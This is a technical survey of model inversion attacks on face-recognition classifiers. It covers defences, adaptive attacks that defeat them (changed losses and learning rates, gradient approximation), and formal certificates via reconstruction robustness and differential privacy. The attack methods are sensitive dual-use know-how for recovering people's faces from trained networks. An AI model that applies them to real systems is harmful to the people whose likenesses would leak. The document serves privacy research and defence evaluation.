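Here $H$ is the entropy of the scores, which is large when the network is unsure, and $\epsilon$ controls how much the scores may change. This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in differential privacy.

Suppose a camera gives a photo scores of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three names, and the algorithm draws the first name, whose average scores are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. With $\epsilon=0.35$, the changes can add up to at most about 0.28, and the new scores are 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08. Because the limit keeps the scores from reaching the average, they still contain some information about the photo. The algorithm also uses an estimated average and holds it fixed, although changing everyone's scores would change the average too.

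In the experiments, the defence works better than its competitors in most cases. On the FaceScrub network, it cut LOKT's attack accuracy from 90.2% to 15.8% and lowered the network's own accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Zhuang and colleagues' tests suggest that it works because a higher temperature makes the random draw more even, so label-only attackers more often receive a misleading name. The theorem doesn't cover this explanation, which concerns random answers to the attacker's generated faces. An attacker could also repeat a query to learn how often each answer comes up. To prevent this, Zhuang and colleagues suggest deriving the random draw from the photo, so that the same photo always gets the same answer.

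The Mirror attack still succeeds 32.2% of the time against the defended network. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets no limit on attack accuracy. Setting one would require a further inequality that bounds the chance of a good reconstruction in terms of the information the attacker actually receives. Such inequalities exist for some kinds of reconstruction, but whether they can be applied to a trained network is a question for later.

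### Defences that add differentially private noise

Fang and colleagues' survey lists some exceptions to its conclusion. One defence, from 2022, randomises the returned scores and has a proof of differential privacy. Other exceptions are for graph data, such as social networks, where the private information includes who is connected to whom. GAP, a method in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise whenever a neural network combines information from neighbouring people or connections. It can guarantee differential privacy for whole nodes, and with $\varepsilon=8$ it correctly classifies 63.2% of the nodes in a Facebook dataset.

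These proofs hold whatever algorithm the attacker uses, a guarantee that none of the penalties, decoys or purifiers provides. Turning such a proof into a statement about a reconstructed face takes more work, and Wang and colleagues argue that noise low enough to keep the network useful can't protect what it learns about a whole population.

Adding noise doesn't give a proof either without a step like the clipping in DP-SGD. The designer must also report the resulting $\varepsilon$. Zhou and colleagues note in their survey that the paper on GRASP, another defence for graphs, reports the noise level $\sigma$ but not $\varepsilon$, so readers can't tell from the published figures how strong the guarantee is.

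## Do these defences hold when the attacker adapts?

Researchers usually test an inversion defence by running a published attack at its published settings. This favours the defence, because several defences work by degrading the gradients that the attack follows, and an attacker whose search kept failing would change the settings. Smith and colleagues changed the settings when attacking networks trained in 13 different ways. In most cases they recovered more faces than the published settings had, sometimes several times as many.

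### One attack with two changes

Nine of the 13 training methods are inversion defences: MID, BiDO, TL-DMI, negative label smoothing, RoLSS, a milder form of RoLSS, Trap-MID, AT-AT, and MIDRE, which erases random patches from the training photos. The other four are training with no defence, MixUp (which trains on blends of two photos and their labels), and adversarial training at two strengths. Smith and colleagues applied each method to every combination of two network designs (ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and two datasets (FaceScrub and CelebA), which gave 52 networks.

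The attacker holds the weights and runs the Plug & Play attack. Smith and colleagues kept its generator and changed only the loss and the learning rate, which sets the size of each search step. In place of the Poincaré loss they used cross-entropy,

$$-\sum_j q_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the network's score for person $j$ and $q_j$ is the score the attacker aims for. One version aims for 1 for the targeted person $c$ and 0 for everyone else. The other copies the targets of negative label smoothing, so that $q_c$ is about 1.05. The first version brings back the fading gradient that the Poincaré loss was meant to prevent. In the second, the gradient $p_c-q_c$ only shrinks to about −0.05 as the score approaches 1, so the search still has a direction to follow.

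Both versions start with a learning rate of 0.05 instead of 0.005. The larger steps can move the search past a poor face where smaller ones would get stuck.

The table gives attack accuracy on FaceScrub. The "adapted" figure is the highest result from the standard attack and the two altered versions.

| Defence | ResNet-152, standard | ResNet-152, adapted | DenseNet-169, standard | DenseNet-169, adapted |
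|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.823 | 0.969 | 0.890 | 0.978 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.105 | 0.692 | 0.208 | 0.839 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.459 | 0.294 | 0.674 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.873 | 0.529 | 0.843 |

On ResNet-152, the adapted attack succeeds against negative label smoothing more than six times as often as the standard attack does, although this defence looks like the best in the table under the standard attack. Trap-MID leaks more under the adapted attack than the undefended ResNet-152 did under the standard attack.

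The defences still have some effect when the attacker adapts. On ResNet-152, TL-DMI cuts the adapted attack's success rate by about half compared with the same attack on an undefended network. It also lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary photos from 94.3% to 89.1%.

On ResNet-152, adapting the attack raised its accuracy for 25 of the 26 combinations of training method and dataset. The exception was AT-AT on FaceScrub. Some of the increases were tiny, such as the one from 0.340 to 0.359 against negative label smoothing on CelebA. Smith and colleagues also made the same changes to IF-GMI, a newer attack that searches the generator's inner layers as well as its input. On FaceScrub, the changes helped against only three of the 13 ResNet-152 networks. Accuracy rose from 0.087 to 0.532 against negative label smoothing, and slightly against the two forms of RoLSS. Against the undefended network,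 it fell from 0.976 to 0.908 at best.

No single attack setting works best against every defence, so an attacker would have to choose one. Smith and colleagues chose the setting that scored highest according to a classifier trained on the private identities, which a real attacker doesn't have. But an attacker who knew the defence could train a similar network with that defence on public faces and use it to choose a setting.

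Some designers had tried to anticipate adaptive attackers. According to Smith and colleagues, negative label smoothing was tested against other losses and other learning rates, but never with both changed together, so the tests missed the combination that works for the attacker. Trap-MID was tested against attackers with different amounts of knowledge about its triggers.

### The same faces scored by two classifiers

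All of these figures depend on the evaluation classifier, which is usually an Inception-v3 network. Smith and colleagues trained a second copy adversarially, which made it less sensitive to faint changes, and scored the same saved images with both. The standard classifier labels 96.9% of real FaceScrub photos correctly, and the adversarially trained one labels 93.3% correctly.

The standard and robust evaluators disagree badly on reconstructions. The standard evaluator gives an attack accuracy of 0.430 for the ResNet-152 with the stronger adversarial training and 0.823 for the undefended network, so by this measure the undefended network leaks about twice as much. The robust evaluator reverses the ranking, with 0.901 for the adversarially trained network and 0.463 for the undefended one.

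The robust evaluator also lowered most of the other FaceScrub scores, including BiDO's, which fell from 0.754 to 0.494. On CelebA, only the scores of the two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks changed by more than 0.1.

The attack builds a reconstruction from whatever features the target network uses, so a standard evaluator may recognise faint patterns that no person could see, or miss facial structure that a person would notice. The robust evaluator may be biased towards images from networks trained the same way. Smith and colleagues say they treat neither evaluator as the truth, yet they also conclude that the standard one understates leakage from robust networks, which an independent evaluation would need to confirm.

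Their results include a third measure, which uses a face recognition network called FaceNet to compute the distance from a reconstruction to the closest private photo of that person. A smaller distance means a closer likeness. Under the standard attack, the distance is 0.806 for the undefended network, 0.758 for the network with weaker adversarial training and 0.849 for the one with stronger adversarial training. These distances don't clearly support either evaluator. A human line-up like the one Fredrikson and colleagues ran in 2015 would be better evidence.

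### How adaptive attacks broke earlier defences

Some defences against adversarial examples have already failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Their designers claimed that the defences resisted white-box attackers, but offered no proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

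One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. The encoding changes in steps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran each image through the real encoding but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. Their attack reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

Another defence randomly resized and padded each photo before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one, covering more of the random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over random choices at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0%. They could not reduce the accuracy claimed for adversarial training, and they found no sign that it obfuscated gradients.

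Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is final, using everything they know about it. By that standard, Smith and colleagues' attacks adapt very little, because they make the same two changes against every network. An attack designed for Trap-MID alone might do better still.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, a random search may find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or an attack without access to the weights may beat one that has them. Another sign is that an attack fails even when the attacker can change the photo without limit, which should defeat any classifier. Researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*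 that the signs don't cover every case and can't settle whether a defence is sound.

Defences against inversion are harder to test than defences against adversarial examples. An attacker looking for adversarial examples can see whether the label changed, and knows that an attack allowed unlimited changes to the input must succeed, so a failure there means the attack is faulty. Nobody knows how many faces a perfect inversion attack would recover from a given network, so there is no similar way to tell whether a low recovery rate is due to a strong defence or a weak attack.

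Smith and colleagues cite this history and a later paper, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020), as a warning for inversion research. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender must show that every attack method fails, because an attacker needs only one that works. This argument strengthened the case for certificates against adversarial examples, and it also applies to inversion.

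### Robust features and recognisable faces

Adversarial and inversion attacks may be more directly connected. *Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks under three inversion attacks. The ordinary networks were trivial to fool with adversarial examples but difficult to invert, because the inversion search could almost always end at a nearby adversarial example. Against the adversarially trained networks, the attacks produced images that showed the main features of the class and blurred the rest.

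*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) turns this observation into a theory of why defences work. It distinguishes between robust features, which still predict the right name after a tiny change to the photo, and non-robust features, which predict the name on ordinary photos but are easy to disrupt. The shape of employee 12's nose might be a robust feature, while a faint texture that nobody would notice might be a non-robust one. According to the theory, existing defences work because they accidentally lead networks to rely on non-robust features. Fang and colleagues reverse the theory in their survey, giving non-robust features as the root cause of leakage.

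Torp and colleagues first argue against the older explanation, that defences work by reducing how much the network depends on its training photos. Their evidence comes from three experiments on FaceScrub:

- They measured HSIC, the dependence that BiDO is meant to reduce, and found that BiDO at its usual settings didn't reduce it. With different settings, HSIC fell from about 72 to below 10 in three of ResNet-152's four main blocks, but attack accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.780 at the usual settings. HSIC in the last block stayed near 72, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it fell there too.
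- They shuffled the names on the training photos. The network memorised 99.6% of the shuffled labels, and the attack failed. But after shuffling, each name covers photos of many people, so there is no single likeness for the attack to find. The result says little about whether someone could recover an individual photo.
- They deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photo, using the same positions each time. Attack accuracy was still 0.592, compared with 0.634 for an undefended network of similar accuracy trained on whole photos. Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, and the attacker's generator can fill in the rest of a face.

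These experiments weaken the older explanation but do not rule it out. HSIC is only one measure of dependence, and the attacks are designed to recover likenesses of people, so a network could resist them and still store particular photos.

### Making a network less robust on purpose

AT-AT (anti-adversarial training) is Torp and colleagues' most direct test of their theory. It adds a loss term that trains the network to change its answer in response to adversarial patterns, whereas ordinary adversarial training trains it to ignore them.

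Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly chose five of them to receive the AT-AT term. Attack accuracy was 0.84 without the term and 0.065 with it. Because the choice was random, the difference is good evidence that the term makes the standard attack fail, but weaker evidence about why. The term might remove recognisable features from what the network has learned, or it might leave them in place and mislead the attacker's search.

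The adaptive tests offer some support for the first explanation. On FaceScrub, neither of Smith and colleagues' altered attacks beat the standard result of 0.058 against the AT-AT version of ResNet-152, but neither was designed specifically to defeat AT-AT. An attacker who knew that the network relied on faint patterns might try to suppress those patterns, for instance by averaging gradients over many noisy copies of each generated face.

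AT-AT makes a network far more vulnerable to small changes in its input. Torp and colleagues' main AT-AT network correctly identifies the person in 93.9% of ordinary FaceScrub photos. If an attacker can change each pixel value by 0.00001, about a four-hundredth of one brightness step, its accuracy falls to 11.9%, while the undefended network's stays at 96%. A firm that used AT-AT on its door camera would make employee 12's face harder to reconstruct, but would also make it much easier for employee 12 to pass as employee 857. Smith and colleagues now describe AT-AT as a tool for studying this trade-off and don't consider it a practical defence.

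### How well robustness predicts leakage

If the theory is right, a network's robustness should predict how much it leaks. Torp and colleagues tested this with a regression across 18 networks, using undefended networks and three defences, MID, BiDO and TL-DMI:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1A+\beta_2A_{0.0025}+\beta_3A_{0.0005}+\beta_4A_{0.00001}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted accuracy of an inversion attack, and the logarithm keeps it between 0 and 1. $A$ is the network's accuracy on ordinary photos, and $A_\epsilon$ is its accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. At the usual limit of 8/255, every network's accuracy was zero or close to it, so Torp and colleagues chose three much smaller limits, all below one step of brightness. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photo by 0.0025 still moves it a Euclidean distance of about 0.97.

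The regression fitted very well. Its pseudo-R², which measures how closely predictions follow the observed values, was 0.952 out of a maximum of 1. Torp and colleagues had limited their claim to these three defences. They expected defences that suppress the attacker's gradients, such as negative label smoothing and RoLSS, to work differently. A separate regression on those defences found no clear link with robustness.

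Smith and colleagues then applied their published formula to 32 networks that it had not been fitted to, including networks that used the defences they had previously excluded, MixUp, or adversarial training. The pseudo-R² was 0.317, which suggested that the relation held only for a narrow range of networks. This result didn't contradict the original theory, which made no claim about those networks.

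They then fitted the formula again, using 16 networks that had either no defence or one of MID, BiDO and TL-DMI, and tested it on the same 32 networks. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and measured attack accuracy.

| Formula | Inversion attack | Evaluator | Pseudo-R² on the 32 networks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | Standard | Standard | 0.317 | 0.343 |
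| Fitted again | Standard | Standard | 0.598 | 0.281 |
| Fitted again | Adapted | Standard | 0.655 | 0.205 |
| Fitted again | Standard | Robust | 0.701 | 0.164 |
| Fitted again | Adapted | Robust | 0.740 | 0.156 |

About two thirds of the improvement from 0.317 to 0.740 comes from refitting the formula on a different set of networks, not from better measurement. Adapting the attack and changing the evaluator account for the rest, from 0.598 to 0.740. These two changes also cut the typical error from 0.281 to 0.156, but that is still too large to reliably distinguish a network that leaks 40% of its faces from one that leaks 55%.

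The formula's coefficients are also unstable. The coefficient for accuracy under the smallest changes was 4.39 in the original regression, meaning that higher accuracy went with more leakage, but it is −1.23 in the final version. Torp and colleagues used the original coefficients to estimate how much robustness a network must give up for each percentage point of privacy. Those estimates are unreliable if the signs change from one set of networks to another.

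Smith and colleagues draw a plausible explanation for the overall pattern from a 2025 account by Peng, Han and colleagues. The attacker can only move among faces that the generator can produce, so any part of the gradient that points towards other images is wasted. In robust networks, more of the gradient follows the eyes, nose and mouth, so more of it is useful to the attacker. Smith and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and the generator's faces on a scale from 0 to 1. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, it was 0.144 for the undefended network, 0.420 for the weaker adversarial training and 0.021 for AT-AT. But alignment alone predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 across the 32 networks. Trap-MID had the lowest alignment of all under the standard attack, 0.011, and the adapted attack still reached 0.873 against it.

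A correlation across networks can help identify which ones to examine more closely, and it can be evidence against a theory that predicts no relation. It can't show that making a particular network more robust will make it leak more, because the networks also differ in accuracy and training. Nor are the 52 networks independent evidence, since they share two datasets and two designs. Even for adversarial training, the direction of the effect depends on the evaluator. The adapted attack recovers fewer faces from the adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks than from the undefended one when measured with the standard evaluator, but more when measured with the robust one.

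Low robustness also does not guarantee privacy. On FaceScrub, the TL-DMI and Trap-MID versions of ResNet-152 are almost equally robust. Both have 0% accuracy when each pixel value may change by 0.0005, and about 84% and 86% when it may change by 0.00001. However, the adapted attack reached 0.459 against TL-DMI and 0.873 against Trap-MID.

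## What would a certificate against inversion have to state?

A robustness certificate limits what a model outputs, whereas an inversion certificate has to limit what someone can infer from the model, which depends partly on what they already knew. Fang and colleagues define a successful inversion attack as one whose realistic results "closely resemble" the private data. A theorem would also need a threshold for closeness and a baseline for how often guesses would succeed by luck.

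| Part | Robustness certificate | Inversion certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | One photo and every photo within distance $r$ | A prior, which gives the probability of each possible secret before the attack |
| What the attacker uses | Any allowed change to the photo | The exposed interface (weights, scores or names) and the prior |
| What counts as failure | The label changes | The reconstruction error falls below a threshold |
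| What to compare with | Nothing | The best guess without the model |

### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, give a definition that contains all of these parts. The secret is one training record $Z$, drawn from a prior $\pi$. The training procedure $M$ takes $Z$ and the other records $D_-$ and returns weights $\theta$. An attack $R$ turns the weights into a reconstruction, and $\ell$ measures its error. The procedure is $(\eta,\gamma)$-reconstruction robust if, for every $D_-$ and every $R$,

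$$\Pr_{Z\sim\pi,\;\theta\sim M(D_-\cup\{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z,R(\theta))\le\eta\big]\le\gamma$$

The certificate would state that no attacker can reconstruct the secret to within error $\eta$ with probability above $\gamma$. This limit also covers attackers who see only scores or names, since anyone with the weights can compute those.

Because the inequality must hold for every $D_-$, it covers an informed attacker, who knows every training record except the target. If the target is photo 17, this attacker has the firm's other 29,999 photos, the weights and the training program. Balle and colleagues admit that such an attacker is unrealistic, but a defence that stops it also stops weaker ones.

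Knowing all the training records but one can be enough to recover the last. In logistic regression trained to its optimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the informed attacker can add up the gradients of the known records to find the missing record's gradient, and from that the record itself. For neural networks, Balle and colleagues trained a second network to turn a classifier's weights into images, and it recovered detailed training images from small classifiers with up to about 100,000 weights.

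The informed attacker doesn't suit a certificate for likenesses, though, because someone who has the other 29 photos of employee 12 already knows what employee 12 looks like. Such a certificate would have to either treat all 30 photos as the unknown record or assume that the attacker knows only the distribution that the data came from. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) call the second option the average-dataset threat model in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*.

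Like mutual information, the definition averages over possible secrets, so a small $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee that an unusual photo is safe.

### Guessing without the model

Suppose the attacker wants only employee 12's hair colour, and 70% of the firm's employees have dark hair. An attacker who always answers "dark" is right 70% of the time without touching the camera. Balle and colleagues write this prior baseline as

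$$\kappa=\sup_{z_0}\;\Pr_{Z\sim\pi}\big[\ell(Z,z_0)\le\eta\big]$$

which is the success rate of the best fixed guess $z_0$. No training procedure can achieve a $\gamma$ below $\kappa$, because the attacker can always ignore the weights. A success rate of 72% would sound alarming here, but the model would have contributed only two percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues call this difference the attacker's advantage.

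A baseline can account for most of a published attack's success. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* uses a baseline that assigns everyone in a census block the block's majority race. It calls this a "non-attack" because the census is supposed to reveal each block's majority race.

A badly chosen baseline can hide a real privacy leak. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction*, imagine a dataset in which each image is the Mona Lisa with probability one half and otherwise a photo of a random citizen. If the attacker succeeds by producing any image in the dataset, guessing the Mona Lisa almost always works, so the baseline is close to 1 and even an attacker who recovers a citizen's private photo can't beat it. The problem is milder if the attacker must reconstruct one particular record, because guessing the Mona Lisa then works only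 half the time.

Their alternative, Narcissus resiliency, uses each attacker as their own baseline. The attacker sees a model trained on dataset $S$ and produces $z$. The definition compares how often $z$ is a valid reconstruction of $S$ with how often it is a valid reconstruction of a fresh dataset $T$ from the same source:

$$\Pr[z\text{ matches }S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[z\text{ matches }T]+\delta$$

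The Mona Lisa matches both equally often, so it doesn't count as a leak, whereas a citizen's photo usually matches only $S$. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues still doubt that any single definition can cover everything people mean by reconstruction.

### What the attacker already knows

One might hope that an attacker with no prior knowledge could learn nothing from the weights. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, examine an attack that Haim and colleagues published in 2022. For certain two-class networks, long training pushes the weights, up to a scale factor, towards a solution of

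$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla_\theta\big[y_i\,\Phi(\theta;x_i)\big],\qquad\lambda_i\ge0$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's score, $x_i$ is a training photo, $y_i$ is its label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of its influence. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for values of $x_i$ and $\lambda_i$ that satisfy the equation.

Other sets of photos can be solutions too. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gradient changes linearly with the photo as long as the same neurons stay active. Replacing a photo $x$ with the pair $x+\alpha\nu$ and $x-\alpha\nu$, where $\nu$ is a direction in pixel space and each new photo has half the original's influence, therefore leaves the weighted sum of gradients unchanged. Refael and colleagues prove that if the training photos don't span the whole pixel space, some of these false training sets lie arbitrarily far from the true one.

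This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the top-left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training photo. The equation then forces every first-layer weight on that pixel to be zero, so replacing a photo with two copies that have values of 1,000 and −1,000 at that pixel fits the equation equally well. But an attacker who knows that pixel values lie between 0 and 1 can reject both copies, and the rest of the face is unchanged in each of them.

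The experiments show how much even this simple knowledge helps. Refael and colleagues added a constant to every pixel value of their CIFAR-10 training images and ran the attack without giving it the constant. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered vague features of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. They suggest a secret shift as a defence, but concede that an attacker might infer the shift from the model, so they have no proof that it works. A certificate for the door camera can't assume that the attacker lacks such knowledge, since modern attacks start with a generator trained on public images of faces.

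An attacker with a list of candidates is in a much stronger position. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here with 100 random bits per record. A program divides each record into 50 pairs and publishes only whether the two bits in each pair are equal. Someone who reads the output still has only a 1/2 chance of guessing any individual bit and a $2^{-50}$ chance of guessing the whole record. But if the attacker has a list of a million records that includes the true one, it will almost certainly be the only record that matches the output.

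Kaplan and colleagues ask whether that attacker extracted the record or already had it. They treat the match as membership inference, since the output only confirms which candidate was in the data. Their own definition of reconstruction assumes that the attacker doesn't know the exact distribution of the data, so it excludes an attacker who has such a list of candidates. They stress that this is not a definition of privacy, because the attacker may still learn sensitive facts. For faces, a list is easy to get, since many of the firm's employees will have photos online.

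### What a useful classifier gives away

Suppose an attacker has collected a million public faces, one per person, and knows that one of them is employee 12's but not which one. Without the camera, the attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing correctly.

The attacker now shows all million faces to the camera. If it recognises employee 12 and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 other people as employee 12, that leaves the right face and about 100 wrong ones. A random pick from these has about a one in a hundred chance of being right. The attacker's odds have improved about 10,000 times, although the camera has not memorised any photographs. The public photo of employee 12 need not be in the training set.

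Any certificate that covers this attacker must therefore allow a $\gamma$ of at least about 1%, although $\kappa$ is one in a million. The advantage, as Kulynych and colleagues define it, is only one percentage point, so a certificate should state both $\gamma$ and $\kappa$. The minimum $\gamma$ also rises as the camera improves. If the camera wrongly accepted only one stranger in a million, the attacker's average chance of success would be about 63%.

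Restricting the interface can lower this limit. An attacker who can test only 1,000 of the million faces will usually not test employee 12's, and succeeds about one time in a thousand. The firm could enforce this cap on a server, but not on a stolen phone, where the attacker can run the network as often as they like. A certificate has to specify which of these interfaces it covers and, for a server, the maximum number of queries.

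Zhang and colleagues prove a more general link between usefulness and inversion. In a simplified version, the attacker starts with a prior $\pi(x)$ over photos and uses the classifier's scores to update it for employee $c$:

$$p_f(x\mid c)=\frac{f_\theta(x)_c\,\pi(x)}{\mathbb E_{x'\sim\pi}[f_\theta(x')_c]}$$

They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far this belief is from the true distribution of employee $c$'s photos. Only the ratio of the score to its average depends on the classifier. The average logarithm of that ratio over the employee's real photos is the classifier's predictive power for that employee. The divergence equals a constant minus this predictive power, so a more predictive classifier always brings the ideal attacker's belief closer to the true distribution.

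The theorem ranks classifiers but doesn't give an attack's success rate. It also assumes that the attacker has a good prior and can compute the updated belief. An earlier analysis linked inversion to overfitting instead, which seems to contradict the theorem. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earlier work concerned records in a particular training set, whereas their theorem concerns what a class looks like in general.

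### Does learning what someone looks like count as a leak?

Some privacy researchers would say that the attacker with a million faces has learned a general fact, and that this is no violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), by Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and nine others, makes this argument about the US census. If studies show that smoking causes cancer, anyone who knows that Mr S. smokes can infer that he has a raised risk. To call this a privacy violation, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". The studies didn't violate his privacy, because they would have reached the same result without him.

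Measuring a leak by how much the attacker's beliefs change therefore overstates the leak. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes this objection to traditional methods that compare beliefs before and after a data release. The objection also applies to the warfarin study by Fredrikson and colleagues. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* points out that the link between genes and dose holds for all patients. The attack was only about 4% more accurate on people in the training data than on people outside it.

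Others answer that leaked class information can do harm whether or not it reveals a particular record. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of an attacker who learns from a model that the people at risk of cancer are mostly older men, which could violate rules that protect the men in the dataset. The harm is more direct with faces, because a stranger who obtains a recognisable portrait of employee 12 can use it to find or impersonate them, whether the portrait copies photo 17 or combines features from all thirty photos.

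The smoking argument works for photo 17, because the camera would still learn employee 12's face from the other 29 photos. It fails for the person as a whole, because without any of the thirty photos the camera would have no category for employee 12. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* notes this exception for face recognition, where each class is one person and an average of the class is therefore recognisable as that person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) also holds that inversion usually reveals features of a class and not of the training data, but makes an exception for cases where the training sample is the entire class.

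The firm can therefore ask for a strong certificate for single photos without making the camera useless. For likenesses, the certificate can only limit what leaks beyond what correct recognition reveals.

### Which error should the certificate measure?

The definition of reconstruction robustness works with any error measure $\ell$, but the choice decides what the certificate means. Pixel distance is the easiest to work with. Suppose the attacker knows only that the secret is a list of $d$ numbers with Euclidean length at most 1, and considers every such list equally likely. The best fixed guess is the centre, and the share of possible secrets within distance $\eta$ of it is exactly

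$$\kappa=\eta^d$$

For $\eta=0.5$ and ten numbers, $\kappa$ is about one in a thousand. For a colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, $\kappa$ has more than 45,000 zeros after the decimal point. It is this small partly because the prior treats random static as just as likely as a face. An attacker with a face generator has a much better prior, for which nobody has an exact formula.

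Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether a person is recognisable. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the error is the average squared difference, brightening a portrait of employee 12 by 0.2 everywhere gives an error of 0.04, although anyone would still recognise them. Replacing the face with a stranger's gives an error of only 0.009 if the face fills a tenth of the picture and the values there differ by 0.3. With a threshold of $\eta=0.02$, the stranger's face counts as a successful reconstruction and the brightened portrait does not.

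Raising the threshold to 0.04 would include the brightened portrait, but a blurred average of many faces might then be close enough to most photos to count as well. In that case $\kappa$ approaches 1 and the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

Learned similarity scores come closer to what people care about. One such score, LPIPS, compares the features that a trained network computes from two images. Balle and colleagues report it alongside pixel error. A face recognition network can compare two faces in a similar way, and a well-trained one will largely ignore changes in brightness.

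These scores are much harder to use in a proof. Calculating $\kappa$ means searching all possible images for the one that is scored as close to the largest number of possible secrets. A practical search can miss the best image, so it gives only a lower bound on $\kappa$, whereas a certificate based on $\kappa$ needs an upper bound. The score also comes from a neural network, which may have adversarial examples. It might place a meaningless pattern close to half the firm's employees, or a recognisable portrait far from the employee it shows.

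The million-face example avoids the problem because the attacker succeeds only by picking the right face from the list. The error is therefore either 0 or 1, $\kappa$ is exactly one in a million, and it is obvious what a correct answer means. But such a certificate doesn't cover an attacker who generates a new portrait.

Balle and colleagues treat the choice of measure and threshold as a policy question, to be decided by identifying the smallest leak that would seriously harm the person. In their example, a reconstructed photo of a car may breach privacy if the licence plate is readable, even if the background is wrong.

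### A statement for each target

A certificate against inversion needs separate statements for training records, class likenesses and private queries. The weights are already fixed when a query arrives, so any randomness has to come from how the system computes its output.

| Target | What the attacker has | What the certificate would state |
|---|---|---|
| A training record, such as photo 17 | The weights and the other 29,999 photos | No attacker reconstructs the photo to within error $\eta$ with probability above $\gamma$. The baseline $\kappa$ is the best guess from the other photos. |
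| A class, such as employee 12's likeness | The weights or a stated number of queries, public faces, and none of the thirty private photos | No attacker produces a recognisable likeness with probability above $\gamma$. The value of $\gamma$ is at least what correct recognition alone gives away. |
| A private query, such as a visitor's photo | The weights and the output for that photo | No attacker reconstructs the photo to within error $\eta$ with probability above $\gamma$. The baseline $\kappa$ is the best guess without the output. |

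## What does differential privacy prove about reconstruction?

Differential privacy can supply the certificate for a single training record. Suppose an attacker wants photo 17 and already has the firm's other 29,999 photos, $D_-$. The attack $R$ succeeds if its reconstruction comes within error $\eta$ of the true photo $Z$, which follows the prior $\pi$. If the training program $M$ satisfies $\varepsilon$-differential privacy with $\delta=0$, then

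$$\Pr_{\theta\sim M(D_-\cup\{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z,R(\theta))\le\eta\big]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\Pr_{\theta\sim M(D_-)}\big[\ell(Z,R(\theta))\le\eta\big]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$$

The first inequality applies the definition of differential privacy to each possible photo and averages over the prior. In the middle expression, the program trained without photo 17, so the attacker learns nothing new about it from the weights and can do no better than the prior baseline $\kappa$. Balle and colleagues state the resulting bound as $\gamma=\kappa e^{\varepsilon}$. A nonzero $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the bound.

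If the best guess without the model works 1% of the time, the limit is 2.7% at $\varepsilon=1$. At $\varepsilon=8$ the formula gives about 30, which rules out nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. For a secret with $N$ equally likely values, Balle and colleagues cite an older limit of $e^{\varepsilon}/(N-1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which applies when neighbouring datasets differ by the replacement of one record. This limit never exceeds 1, but for 100 candidates at $\varepsilon=8$ it is 96.8%, which is hardly more useful.

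The proof works for any error measure, including learned similarity scores, because the measure affects the limit only through $\kappa$. The same $\varepsilon$ can therefore give a strong guarantee against one attacker and no useful guarantee against another. At $\varepsilon=8$, an attacker who has a million equally likely candidates for photo 17 succeeds at most 0.3% of the time.

An attacker who knows only that the secret is a vector of $d$ numbers with norm at most 1 has a far smaller baseline, $\kappa=\eta^d$. Balle and colleagues prove that this attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially with $d$ as long as $\varepsilon$ grows more slowly than $d$. For a 224 × 224 colour photo and $\eta=0.5$, the upper bound on that chance is negligible even at $\varepsilon=50{,}000$. But this guarantee assumes the attacker considers random static as likely as a face.

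### Tighter limits for DP-SGD

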